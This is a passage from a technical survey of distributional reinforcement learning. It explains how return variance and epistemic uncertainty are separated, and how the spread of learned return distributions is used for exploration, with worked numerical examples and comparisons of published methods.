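Averaging over beliefs gives the learner's current best guess of how random the outcome is. The true amount may be higher or lower, so the average is not a bound on it. For example, Agent One's figure at s0 is 16.5, but the real return variance there is either 9 or 24. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point about entropy, another measure of uncertainty.

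More data will move Agent One's figure toward one of those two numbers. If p turns out to be 0.8, the average return variance at s0 rises from 16.5 to 24, and the total rises from 18.75 to 24 even though the agent now knows p. A rising total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become more uncertain about the expected value. If p turns out to be 0.2, both fall to 9. The agent considers the two cases equally likely, so it expects the average return variance to stay at 16.5 and the total to drop by 2.25, the posterior variance that the data would remove.

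Clements and colleagues divide the total variance differently, by comparing environments quantile by quantile, and prove that their two components add up to the total. At s1, the return's quantiles at levels between 0.2 and 0.8 are 0 if p is 0.2 and 10 if p is 0.8, and the other quantiles are the same in both environments. Averaging the quantiles over the two environments gives 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Clements and colleagues define the aleatoric part as the variance of this averaged distribution, which is 10. The total is still 25, so the epistemic part is 15. It exceeds the posterior variance of 9 because it also counts disagreement about the shape of the distribution, not only about its mean. Two papers can therefore correctly report different "epistemic variances" for the same agent.

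### Return variance in an estimated model

Sobel's formula works the same way with the real transition probabilities as with the agent's estimates, but the result means something different. For Agent One at s1, the return variance is 16 in every environment the agent considers possible, but the formula gives 25 in the posterior-mean model because it also includes 9 from the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

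If Agent One believed that p was either 0 or 1, as with the route in the first section, the formula would still give 25, but all of it would come from not knowing which value was correct. Luis and colleagues note that a posterior-mean model can be random even when every environment it averages over is deterministic.

The same holds for agents that learn from simulated experience. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that next states drawn from an uncertain model carry both kinds of uncertainty, and so do the resulting returns. A distributional agent trained on transitions from the posterior-mean model will therefore learn a return distribution that is wider or narrower than the real one, depending on what it has not yet learned. If its designers attribute the whole spread to chance, a cautious version of the agent may avoid an unfamiliar route because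 it seems too random, even though a few trips would show that it is reliable.

A model built from observed frequencies has a different fault. After one attempt from s1 that ends in a win, the estimated p is 1, so the formula gives a return variance of 0. This is neither the real return variance nor the total predictive variance, because the agent has treated its estimate of p as the true value.

### The three quantities compared

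How each quantity changes with more data depends on whether the agent considers the true value of p possible. Suppose the true p is 0.5, which Agent One has excluded, and the agent wins 55 of 100 attempts from s1. It will then consider p = 0.8 about a million times as likely as p = 0.2. Its posterior variance will be almost zero, and it will estimate the value as 8 when the true value is 5. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives a related warning that a standard information-based measure of epistemic uncertainty only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run, and that the error can be large.

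The limits in the table assume that the agent considers the real environment possible and keeps collecting data about every state that its policy can reach.

| Quantity | What it averages over | Limit with more data | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return variance | Chance within each possible environment, then the environments | The real return variance, which is above zero wherever returns are random | A policy with more predictable returns; new data may raise or lower the estimate |
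| Posterior variance of value | The possible environments only, after chance has averaged out within each | Zero | Data about the states the policy reaches, or a policy that keeps to familiar states |
| Total predictive variance | Chance and the possible environments together | The real return variance | Anything that lowers one part without raising the other by as much; new data lower it on average but can raise it |

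## Does the spread of a learned return distribution show what an agent does not know?

Once a distributional agent has finished learning, the spread of its return distribution should reflect only the randomness of the returns. But the agent has to explore long before then, while part of the spread still comes from errors in its estimates. Researchers disagree about whether the agent can use this part to identify what it has yet to learn. If it can, a single network could guide exploration without an ensemble or a model of the environment.

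### A bonus that fades on a schedule

Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, argue that the spread can show what an agent does not know. Suppose an action always gives the same return. A quantile network starts with its quantiles at arbitrary positions, and training gradually draws them together. Any remaining spread is estimation error, because the return does not vary. If the return is random, the spread reflects both estimation error and that randomness, and only the error fades with training.

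The simplest way to use the spread is to score each action by its estimated mean plus a fixed multiple c of the distribution's standard deviation. Mavrin and colleagues show that this fails when an agent chooses among ten actions with random payoffs, where the best action has a standard deviation of 1 and the others have 5. For example, if the best action has a mean of 1.5 and another has a mean of 1, then with c = 1 their scores settle at 2.5 and 6. The agent keeps choosing the worse action, however often it has tried both.

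Mavrin and colleagues therefore replace c with a multiplier that shrinks with the number of steps t, at a rate they take from the statistical theory of quantile estimates:

$$c_t = c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

With c = 1, the multiplier falls below 0.125 after about 380 steps, and from then on the best option in the example has the higher score. In the paper's simulation, the fading bonus did far better than the fixed one.

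They also found that the distributions learned in the Atari game *Pong* were lopsided. Since an exploring agent cares about how good an action might be, they compute the bonus from the upper half of the quantiles only:

$$\sigma_+^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=N/2}^{N}\big(\theta_{N/2} - \theta_i\big)^2$$

Here θ<sub>N/2</sub> is the median. The agent takes the action with the highest mean plus c<sub>t</sub>σ<sub>+</sub> and makes no other exploratory moves.

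In a test with lopsided payoffs, this bonus clearly outperformed one based on the full variance. The result is surprising because the upper-half bonus should steer the agent away from the best option. That option has its long tail below the mean, while the others have theirs above it, so once the estimates settle, its σ<sub>+</sub> is only about a sixth of theirs. The full variance is the same for all the options.

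Mavrin and colleagues tested their agent on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, and report an average gain of 483 percent in cumulative reward over a quantile network that explores at random. A few games in which the baseline earns very little can dominate such an average, and the paper highlights a large gain in *Venture*. Their agent also did better in 12 of 14 games known to be hard to explore, which is a more robust result. Keeping the multiplier constant made performance in *Venture* much worse.

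In a driving simulator, the agent reached near-optimal safety rewards twice as fast as the baseline. After training, Mavrin and colleagues used the same learned distribution to measure risk, having the car choose actions by the 10 percent quantile of their return instead of the mean. The car then drove 4.55 km between crossings into the opposite lane, up from 1.35 km. But it hit other cars more often, once every 0.70 km instead of every 1.53 km, although with less than half the impact.

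### Exploring where nothing is random

In a deterministic environment, the only source of chance is the agent's own policy. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018), in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, argue that an agent should then be optimistic about a wide return distribution. Suppose one door leads to a return of 0 or 10, depending on what the agent does next, and another always leads to 5. An agent that still acts partly at random may average 5 behind both doors. But it can learn to get 10 every time behind the first, so the top of that distribution shows what it could achieve. If a coin toss decided between 0 and 10 instead, the agent could not raise its average behind that door.

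Moerland and colleagues tested the idea on a chain of states with two actions in each. One action, picked at random when the chain is set up, leads onward, and the agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly all the way to the end. For a chain of length 100, an agent choosing at random would need about 10<sup>30</sup> episodes on average to see the reward once. Agents that added about two standard deviations of the learned return distribution to its mean consistently solved this chain across ten repetitions, while an agent that explored with occasional random moves learned nothing on the longer chains. Agents that explored using the return distribution also learned better on FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes, after the researchers removed the random slipping that normally makes the task hard.

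They explain that a wrong action on the chain ends the episode, so its return distribution quickly narrows to a spike at 0. The distributions along the correct path stay wide for longer, which leads the agent to follow that path.

An earlier version of the method shows more clearly what the spread measures. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ for each action, and training reduces the squared difference between σ(s, a) and γσ(s′, a′). Unlike Sobel's recursion, this update adds no variance at any step, so in a task whose episodes always end, its only solution is a σ of zero everywhere. Although the name of σ suggests return variance, any width that remains reflects unfinished learning. It is left over from the network's initial outputs and disappears as training works back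 from the ends of episodes.

The 2017 agents learned on shorter chains but had trouble at length 100. The best of them combined this σ with a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On standard tasks where exploration is easier, the methods did about as well as random exploration. Both papers limit the approach to deterministic environments, and the later one leaves open how the spread relates to epistemic uncertainty about the mean.

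### An agent with nothing left to learn

In their 2018 paper on random priors, Osband and colleagues prove that return spread can mislead an agent indefinitely. In their lemma, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always gives 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. Both reward distributions are known to the agent, so its posterior variance of value is zero.

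With correct Thompson sampling, the agent draws from its beliefs about each action's mean. Here the draws are always 0.5 and 1 − ε, so the agent takes the sure payment every time and has no regret. Now suppose it mistakenly draws from the return distributions. The draw for the coin is 1 half the time, which beats 1 − ε, so the agent picks the coin on half of all steps. Each time, it gives up 1 − ε for an average of one half, a loss of ½ − ε. Its expected regret after T steps is therefore

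$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \epsilon\right)T$$

With ε = 0.1, the agent loses 0.4 on half of the steps, an average of 0.2 per step. Over 1,000 steps it earns about 700 instead of 900, and it loses about 200 more over the next 1,000. More data cannot reduce this loss, because the return distributions the agent samples from are already correct.

The lemma is consistent with the results on the chain. In a deterministic environment, each return distribution narrows to a single value once the policy settles, so no spread remains to mislead the agent. The spread may still carry useful information early in training, but the lemma shows that an agent in a random environment needs some way to remove the part due to chance. Osband and colleagues add that the opposite mistake, using posterior variance to measure risk, can be just as damaging. A cautious agent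 that did this would see no risk in the coin.

### How estimation error enters the spread

A quantile network builds its targets from its own estimates for the next state. As those estimates change, the quantiles follow at different speeds. Suppose a return is always 10, but all the quantile estimates start at 0. With the loss described earlier and a step size of 0.1, each update raises the estimate for level τ by 0.1τ until it reaches 10.

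| Updates | Quantile at level 0.1 | Quantile at level 0.5 | Quantile at level 0.9 | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The spread grows and then disappears even though the return is certain. *StructRL* (2026) describes the same pattern in distributional agents, where a state's estimated variance often rises when new information first reaches it and then settles. This supports Mavrin and colleagues' claim that the spread contains signs of unfinished learning.

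However, the size of this spread depends on how far the estimates have to move. If they had started at 10, the spread would have been zero throughout, even though the agent knew no more. The spread also depends on the number of updates rather than the amount of data. An agent that tosses a coin once, sees heads and trains on that toss 1,000 times will predict heads with no spread.

Scarce data don't reliably make a fitted distribution wide. *ADDQ* (2025) works out a simple case with normally distributed returns of variance σ². The sample variance of N returns is σ² on average for any N of at least 2, and its own variance is 2σ⁴/(N − 1), so having fewer returns makes the estimate less reliable but no larger on average. With two returns, the sample variance is below σ² about 68 percent of the time. *ADDQ* uses the variance of the learned distribution to decide how strongly to correct for overestimated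 values. This doesn't require separating return variance from uncertainty about expected value, because both lead to overestimation.

Methods that learn variance from squared errors have a related problem. These errors include the error in the agent's value estimate, but an estimate that happens to be right adds nothing to them, even if it is a guess based on no data. The agent also measures these errors only in states it has visited, so it cannot use them to detect uncertainty about states it has never visited.

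For states the agent has not visited, the predicted return distribution depends on how the network generalises. The loss only measures errors on recorded transitions, so two networks can fit those transitions equally well and predict very different spreads elsewhere. A network trained mostly on predictable states may predict a narrow distribution for a new one, because the same weights produce both predictions. Nothing in the loss makes the spread wider for unfamiliar states. A Bayesian agent starts with a wide prior, which only relevant evidence can narrow. In their comparison of methods, Osband and colleagues fault distributional reinforcement learning because its spread doesn't shrink as a posterior should and because it has no prior to motivate exploration.

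Teng, van de Panne and Wood (2022), in *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, nonetheless argue that a distributional network will probably show a higher variance for unfamiliar actions, because early in training an agent's targets often involve estimates for actions it has rarely tried. The agent cannot correct these estimates without trying the actions, and the errors pass from state to state. This tendency is plausible, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

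### Whether a schedule can remove the part due to chance

A shrinking multiplier does avoid the problem in Osband and colleagues' lemma in the long run. With ε = 0.1, an agent that adds c<sub>t</sub> standard deviations to the mean prefers the coin only while c<sub>t</sub> is above 0.8. With c = 50, the constant that Mavrin and colleagues used for Atari, the agent prefers the coin for about 41,500 steps. With c = 1, c<sub>t</sub> never reaches 0.8, so the agent never mistakenly prefers the coin.

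But the schedule depends only on t, the total number of steps, so it shrinks the bonus by the same factor for every state and action. Classical exploration bonuses are proportional to √(log t/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Suppose an agent has tried one action 9,990 times and another 10 times. The classical formula gives 0.03 for the first action and 0.96 for the second. The formula of Mavrin and colleagues gives a multiplier of 0.03 for both, so any difference between their bonuses must come from the learned spreads.

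In the earlier section's example, one route has an average return of 5 after a thousand trips and the other has an average of 4 after two trips. If the learned spreads are equal, the bonuses are equal too, and the agent never takes the second route again. The classical bonus for the second route would keep growing until the agent tried it again.

The schedule also makes the bonus too small in places the agent discovers late. With c = 50, the multiplier is 4.2 after 1,000 steps and 0.19 after a million. An agent that first opens a door at step one million therefore gives the room behind it a bonus 22 times smaller than it would have given the same spread at step 1,000, even though it has no more data about the room. *StructRL* shows that new information reaches different states at different times. This uneven learning is why an agent needs to explore, but a uniform schedule shrinks the bonus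 as if learning proceeded at the same rate everywhere.

While the multiplier is still large, the bonus also rewards actions whose returns vary by chance. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) find in *Pitfall of Optimism* that the schedule makes the agent persistently prefer risky actions, which biases the data it collects. In their alternative, the agent randomly reweights the quantiles for each choice, sometimes favouring the upper tail and sometimes the lower. The amount of reweighting allowed shrinks over time. They prove that this method converges to the best expected return, and it outperformed other distributional methods on 55 Atari games. Their agent still uses the spread to vary its behaviour, but it doesn't prefer an action because its distribution is wide.

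*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tries to improve the fading bonus, which it describes as effective but without a theoretical guarantee for the upper-half formula. In three Atari games, agents explored better when a different method made the quantile estimates more accurate. If the bonus worked mainly because the quantiles were still wrong, greater accuracy should have weakened it. But better estimates also improve the agent's choices in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish why the bonus works.

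In *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out that the bonus could become extremely unstable in networks that draw new quantile levels at every update. They instead trained a second network to copy the main network's return distributions, and used the distance between the two networks' distributions as the bonus, because the copy tends to be poor for actions the agent has seldom tried. This bonus worked best with a constant multiplier. On 55 Atari games, it raised the median score from 212 to 237 percent of a human baseline. It responds to novelty because the copying error falls as the second network trains on familiar actions, whether or not their returns are random.

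### Measuring the spread against real returns

Teng and colleagues compared learned distributions with real returns on a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to move. They also changed the training targets to combine samples from eight possible next actions instead of one. With this change, the spread was wider than in the standard network early in training and much narrower by the end, as one would want from a measure of what the agent does not know.

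With these targets and a bonus for high spread, the agent scored an average of 2,218 after 200,000 steps, compared with 1,154 for the standard distributional agent. The scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,394. On an easier task with a four-legged robot, the new agent scored lower than the standard one, 1,088 against 1,558. When Teng and colleagues added the bonus to the standard network without changing its targets, the bonus made little difference until late in training.

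They then ran each trained humanoid policy 500 times from a fixed starting position. For the standard network, the average distance between predicted and real returns was 265, while the real returns averaged only 480. The network had trained for five million steps, and every episode begins in a similar position, so a lack of visits cannot explain most of this error. The combined targets reduced the distance to 164.

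Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, ran a larger check on simplified Atari games, using 33 training runs of three distributional algorithms. Prasad looked for states in which the learned distributions implied a trade-off in risk between the two best actions, meaning that neither action was at least as good as the other at every quantile. A choice between a certain 5 and an equal chance of 0 or 10 is one example. Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of each state and played it out 2,000 times per action to measure the real distributions.

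Tests against real returns refuted between 40 and 95 percent of the predicted trade-offs that ranked in the largest 2 percent, depending on the game and the algorithm. After correction for the number of tests, they confirmed no prediction in any of the 1,617 states tested. Assigning the quantile network's predicted trade-offs to states at random gave about the same refutation rate, 81 percent compared with 79 percent for the original predictions. The predictions therefore contained almost no information about where the real risks were.

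The test itself could detect real risk. In a corridor where the agent chose at each step between a guaranteed payment and a gamble whose size it could see, the test confirmed 97 percent of the trade-offs, and the predicted sizes correlated with the true ones at 0.92. Quantile networks can thus learn real return variance in a simple enough environment.

If the false trade-offs reflected a lack of data, they should have faded as the agent gathered more. In the game *Breakout*, they were common after 500,000 steps and still common after three million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all three games, the largest predicted trade-offs grew during training in all 15 runs of the quantile network. When two networks were trained on the same game from different random starts, one typically reproduced less than 4 percent of the size of the other's largest predictions, so the largest predictions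 depended more on the training run than on the state.

Some of the clearest examples came from *Breakout* positions in which the ball was already lost. The network predicted wide return distributions for these positions, even though all 2,000 continuations gave the same return. They made up a fifth of the positions with the largest predicted trade-offs. Their outcomes are not random, and the positions are familiar because an agent passes through similar ones whenever it loses. Prasad concludes that the spread comes from the training process, including targets that shift as the policy changes.

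Prasad tested predictions about risk in states that trained agents reach in normal play, so the results don't show how the spread behaves in new states or in the first few thousand steps, which is where Mavrin and colleagues expect the spread to be most useful. A direct test would compare the spread with the number of visits to each state and the error in its estimated value, while holding the randomness of the returns constant.

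Distributional exploration remains an active field, and *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) lists several such methods. The evidence for treating the spread as a sign of ignorance is strongest in deterministic tasks, where distributions start wide and become narrower as the agent trains on them. In random environments, the game scores show that a bonus based on the spread can help an agent explore, but not that the spread is wide where the agent lacks data. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* also notes that distributional learning alone has no natural way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

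## Methods that estimate both quantities separately

If the spread of one learned return distribution doesn't reliably show where data are lacking, an agent needs a separate estimate for that. Risk and ignorance also call for different responses. Repeating an action teaches the agent more about it, which can improve later choices, but doesn't make its returns less variable, so an agent that wants predictable returns has to avoid risky actions. The coin and the untried route from the first section have the same total predictive variance. An agent that penalises this total avoids both and never learns whether the route is good, while an agent that rewards it keeps choosing the coin.

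Most methods that estimate both quantities train an ensemble in which each member learns a full return distribution, usually as a list of quantiles. For any state and action, the agent has a table with a row for each member and a column for each quantile. The spread along a row is one member's estimate of how much returns vary by chance. The spread down a column measures how much the members disagree, which should reflect a lack of data.

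### Splitting the table

Researchers turn this table into two numbers in different ways, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose there are two members and two quantiles:

| | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Mean of the row | Variance of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the members | 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Variance across the members | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |

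All variances here are population variances, which divide by the number of values. The four predictions together have a mean of 5 and a variance of 13.

Under the law of total variance, the aleatoric part, which is due to chance, is the average of the members' own variances, (25 + 1)/2 = 13. The epistemic part is the variance of their means, which is 0 because both members predict a mean return of 5. Under the quantile-by-quantile split of Clements and colleagues, described earlier, the epistemic part is the average disagreement per quantile, which is 4, and the aleatoric part is the variance of the averaged quantiles, which is 9. Hoel and colleagues' Ensemble Quantile Networks also use the variance of the averaged quantiles for the aleatoric part, but they use the variance of the members' means for the epistemic part. This gives 9 and 0, which leaves out 4 of the total variance of 13.

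In the second row below, member 2's predictions change to 4 and 14. The members now predict the same spread of returns but different means. Each cell lists the part due to chance first, then the epistemic part.

| Members' quantiles | Total variance | Law of total variance | Clements and colleagues | Hoel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) and (4, 6) | 13 | 13 and 0 | 9 and 4 | 9 and 0 |
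| (0, 10) and (4, 14) | 29 | 25 and 4 | 25 and 4 | 25 and 4 |

The variance of the members' means measures an agent's uncertainty about the expected value. It is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. The measure of Clements and colleagues is 4 in both cases, so an agent cannot use it to determine whether the members disagree about the expected value or only about the spread.

The difference between the methods is always S, the members' disagreement about the shape of the distribution. S is calculated by subtracting each member's mean from its quantiles, taking the variance of the results down each column, and averaging over the columns. It is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Clements and colleagues move S from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part, while Hoel and colleagues remove it from the aleatoric part without adding it to the epistemic part.

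The method of Hoel and colleagues can leave out most of the total variance. Suppose one of ten members predicts a return of −10 or 10 with equal probability and the other nine predict exactly 0. The total variance is 10, but the method gives 1 for chance and 0 for epistemic uncertainty. An agent that trusts its decision whenever both numbers are low would ignore the one member that predicts a 50% chance of a serious loss.

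A good argument for counting S as epistemic is that more data would show which member is right about the spread, and a cautious agent needs to know that. Clements and colleagues also check the case before training, when the network weights are random and average to zero. Each quantile then has the same average across networks, so their method's aleatoric part is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic, as it should be. Under the law of total variance, the arbitrary spread within each untrained network would count as aleatoric. Still, an agent that maximises its expected return gains nothing directly from resolving a disagreement about spread alone.

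*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) describes a method designed for close comparison with that of Clements and colleagues. It measures aleatoric uncertainty as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the return, and epistemic uncertainty as the average width of the uncertainty bands around those two percentiles. The epistemic measure therefore captures uncertainty about the tails of the distribution, which can be large even when uncertainty about the mean is small.

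### Two networks and a windy cliff

Training many networks is expensive, so Clements and colleagues estimate both parts from two. They use an approximate form of Bayesian sampling in which training pulls each network toward its own random set of weights. With y<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> and y<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup> for the two networks' estimates of quantile i, and averages taken over the quantiles, the estimators are

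$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \operatorname{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\, y_i^B\big)$$

The covariance is high when both networks predict widely spread quantiles, so a wide spread that only one of them predicts contributes little to the aleatoric part. If the two networks are the members (0, 10) and (4, 6), the epistemic estimate is 8 and the aleatoric estimate is 5. If both draws give the same member, the epistemic estimate is 0 and the aleatoric estimate is 25 for (0, 10) or 1 for (4, 6). Averaged over the four equally likely pairs of draws, the epistemic estimate is 4 and the aleatoric estimate is 9, which match the full calculation.

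Clements and colleagues also prove that the variance of a single network's quantiles is too high on average. In the example, it is 25 or 1, with an average of 13 instead of 9. But under the law of total variance, the part due to chance is 13, so whether this is a bias depends on how one defines that part.

The two-network estimates become precise as the number of quantiles grows, provided the errors in different quantiles are uncorrelated. But uncorrelated errors largely cancel when the agent averages its quantiles to get the mean, so with 50 quantiles whose errors have equal variance, the variance of the mean is only a fiftieth of the epistemic estimate. If the errors instead move together, the estimate does measure uncertainty about the mean, but it is effectively a variance computed from two numbers. For normally distributed errors, it then falls below a tenth of the correct value about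 a quarter of the time. In a test on a simple prediction problem, networks with 10 units per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor estimates, while networks with 100 units gave estimates close to those of an ensemble of 20.

The agent of Clements and colleagues subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean return, which a third network learns. It then explores by Thompson sampling around this adjusted mean, with a variance proportional to the epistemic estimate.

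The test environment is a grid of two rows and five columns beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 at the goal. On the ledge, wind has a 5 percent chance of knocking it off the cliff, which restarts the environment. The path along the ledge has a mean return of 4.8, while the safe path always returns 4. If the agent subtracts λ times the standard deviation from the mean return, with λ = 0.5, it should prefer the safe path when the standard deviation on the ledge is above 1.6.

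Over 30 training runs, a standard quantile agent fell most often, because it used the ledge and also made random moves. A version of the new agent with λ = 0 made no purely random moves but still used the ledge. Two cautious versions learned to take the safe path. The one that measured chance by a single network's quantile variance took longer to find it and fell more often than the one that used the covariance. The test shows that separate estimates can help an agent avoid risk while it is still learning. It doesn't show that the epistemic estimate measures uncertainty about the value, since no version used the variance of the networks' means.

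On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, the version with λ = 0 clearly outperformed the standard quantile agent and an ensemble agent that explores by following one member at a time. At the end of training, this version still chose an action other than the one with the highest estimated mean 10 to 20 percent of the time. The standard agent did worse when it made more random moves, so Clements and colleagues conclude that the epistemic estimate helps the agent choose when to explore.

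### Shared targets and small ensembles

The two networks in this agent learn from the same targets, built from the main network's predictions for the next state. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic estimate therefore covers only this one bootstrapped step, not the whole return, but argue that it still identifies actions the agent has seldom tried. However, if an agent has opened a door a thousand times without exploring the room behind it, the two networks will give similar values for opening the door because both learned from the same predictions about the room, so the agent has no indication at the door of how much it might learn inside.

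Moerland and colleagues traced this problem in 2017 to the standard target, which treats the next state's value as known. Hoel and colleagues avoid it by giving each ensemble member its own targets and a fixed random prior, as in the ensembles of Osband and colleagues described earlier. They also train each member on its own random selection of the data. Each member's targets are based on the action with the highest value under that member's estimates, so some of the variation between members reflects differences in which policy to follow rather than uncertainty about the value of a given policy.

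This design estimates variance inaccurately if it has too few members. If the priors are too weak, the members give similar predictions even for unfamiliar states, and if they are too strong, the trainable networks have difficulty correcting for them. In the driving tests described in a later section, these settings mattered little in familiar traffic but determined how well the agent recognised unfamiliar traffic. A designer who checks only performance in familiar traffic could therefore miss a faulty uncertainty estimate.

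The variance across ensemble members is a less reliable measure of uncertainty when there are few members. If their value estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the population variance falls below a tenth of the true variance about 14 percent of the time with three members, but less than 0.1 percent of the time with ten. Real members usually share an architecture and much of their data, so they agree more often than independent draws would. Larger ensembles also need more computation. On a desktop computer, Hoel and colleagues needed 24 hours to train one quantile network and 96 hours for an ensemble of ten.

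### Return variance as observation noise

An agent can also use return variance to decide where to explore. When returns are noisy, a single trial reveals little about their mean. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimistic bonuses and Thompson sampling ignore this. Their agent weighs the possible cost of each action against what it would learn, and picks the action with the lowest ratio

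$$\frac{\hat\Delta(a)^2}{\log\big(1 + \sigma(a)^2/\rho(a)^2\big)}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the ensemble members' value estimates, and ρ² is the return variance estimated by a separate distributional output of the network. The regret estimate Δ̂ is the highest plausible value of any action minus the lowest plausible value of the action being evaluated, where plausible values are those within λ standard deviations of the mean.

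The denominator measures information gain. If an agent's belief about a mean is normal with variance σ², and it observes one return with normal noise of variance ρ², Bayes' rule reduces the variance of the belief to σ²ρ²/(σ² + ρ²). The logarithm in the denominator is twice the resulting reduction in entropy. With σ² = 1, one return lowers the variance to 0.5 if ρ² is 1, but only to 0.96 if ρ² is 25.

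Suppose a reliable action has an estimated value of 5 and a return variance of 1, while a noisy action has an estimated value of 6 and a return variance of 25. Both actions have σ² = 1, and λ = 1. The highest plausible value is then 7, so the regret estimate is 3 for the reliable action and 2 for the noisy one.

| | Regret estimate squared | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable action | 9 | 0.69 | 13 |
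| Noisy action | 4 | 0.039 | 102 |

An optimistic agent would try the noisy action, whose upper limit is 7 instead of 6. The information-directed agent tries the reliable one, because it needs fewer trials to find out whether that action is better than it looks. If the estimated values don't change, it switches to the noisy action after 20 trials, when it has little left to learn about the reliable one. Return variance affects the choice here only through how much the agent would learn from a trial, not as a penalty for risk or a bonus.

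Nikolov and colleagues compared a version that treats all actions as equally noisy with one that estimates the noise. They ran each version three times on 55 Atari games. The scores are percentages of a human baseline.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with Thompson sampling | 553 | 139 |
| Information-directed, constant noise | 757 | 187 |
| C51, a distributional agent without an ensemble | 721 | 178 |
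| Information-directed, estimated noise | 1,058 | 253 |

The comparison between the two information-directed agents is the most informative because they use the same basic network, and the distributional output did not influence the layers it shared with the ensemble. The rise in the median from 187 to 253 therefore comes mainly from how the agent explored, not from the other benefits of distributional training.

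But the noise term doesn't measure only return variance. The Atari emulator is deterministic, and Nikolov and colleagues point out that targets vary in any environment while the policy is changing. Including this variation does little harm here, since a moving target also makes a single observation less informative. Nikolov and colleagues also divide each action's return variance by the average over all actions in the same state. A state where every action is very noisy then looks the same as one where every action is nearly predictable, so the agent can't tell how much it would learn from a trial in absolute terms.

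Clements and colleagues raise the more serious objection that in unfamiliar states, the learned spread of returns reflects ignorance as well as chance. If an untried action has a true return variance of 1 but the network predicts 25, its information gain is calculated as 0.04 instead of 0.69. The agent will then avoid the action as too noisy to learn from, even though a few trials would be very informative.

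### Choosing which experiences to replay

Many agents store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. Prioritized replay, a common method, picks transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often. These errors are partly due to chance, so an agent may keep replaying noisy transitions after it has learned their average. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* replaces the error with half the logarithm of 1 + E/A, where E estimates epistemic uncertainty and A is the variance of the averaged quantiles. This is the same information gain, used to choose stored transitions instead of new actions.

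E is the average disagreement per quantile plus the squared distance between the target and the ensemble's mean prediction. The second term is needed because members can all make the same wrong prediction. In the previous section's example, the return was always 10, and a network that started from 0 had quantiles of 1, 5 and 9 after 100 updates. If every member had these quantiles, their disagreement would be 0 and the variance of the averaged quantiles would be 10.7. Without the second term, the agent would treat all the uncertainty as randomness in the return, although the return is certain and the network just hasn't finished learning. The squared distance to the target is 25, so E does detect the error.

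The first test had five actions, all with a mean reward of 2 and with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. An agent that prioritized replay by temporal-difference error chose the noisiest action too often. The new priority led to more accurate estimates than this error or a count of past updates, and it did about as well as a priority based on the true error, which an agent cannot know in practice. In a grid world with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, an agent using the new priority learned faster than one that used temporal-difference error.

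On 57 Atari games, with ten ensemble members and three runs per game, the new priority gave a higher median score than replay by temporal-difference error in an otherwise identical ensemble. It also outperformed random replay and a priority based on the epistemic estimate alone, both in the same ensemble. Dividing by the aleatoric estimate therefore helped, which supports keeping both estimates. The agent trained each member on a random half of the replayed transitions to keep the members from becoming too similar. Because the members shared most of their layers, training took only about 162 hours, compared with 149 for a single quantile network.

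The distance term puts randomness from the target back into the epistemic estimate, E. The target is a sampled reward, or a reward plus a prediction, so its average squared distance from a perfect prediction equals its variance. In the five-action test, E would settle near 4.41 for the noisiest action and 0.01 for the quietest, instead of reaching 0. Dividing by A removes most of this difference, because A settles near the same values and the ratio is then about 1 for every action. The priority is therefore more reliable than E alone, which would overstate ignorance wherever rewards are random.

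### How well the two estimates behave in tests

Higher scores are only indirect evidence that an agent has separated the two quantities. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues tested the estimates more directly in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They argue that epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains in one environment and should be higher in a very different one. They also expect an agent to learn faster and cope better with changed conditions when it samples its actions from epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

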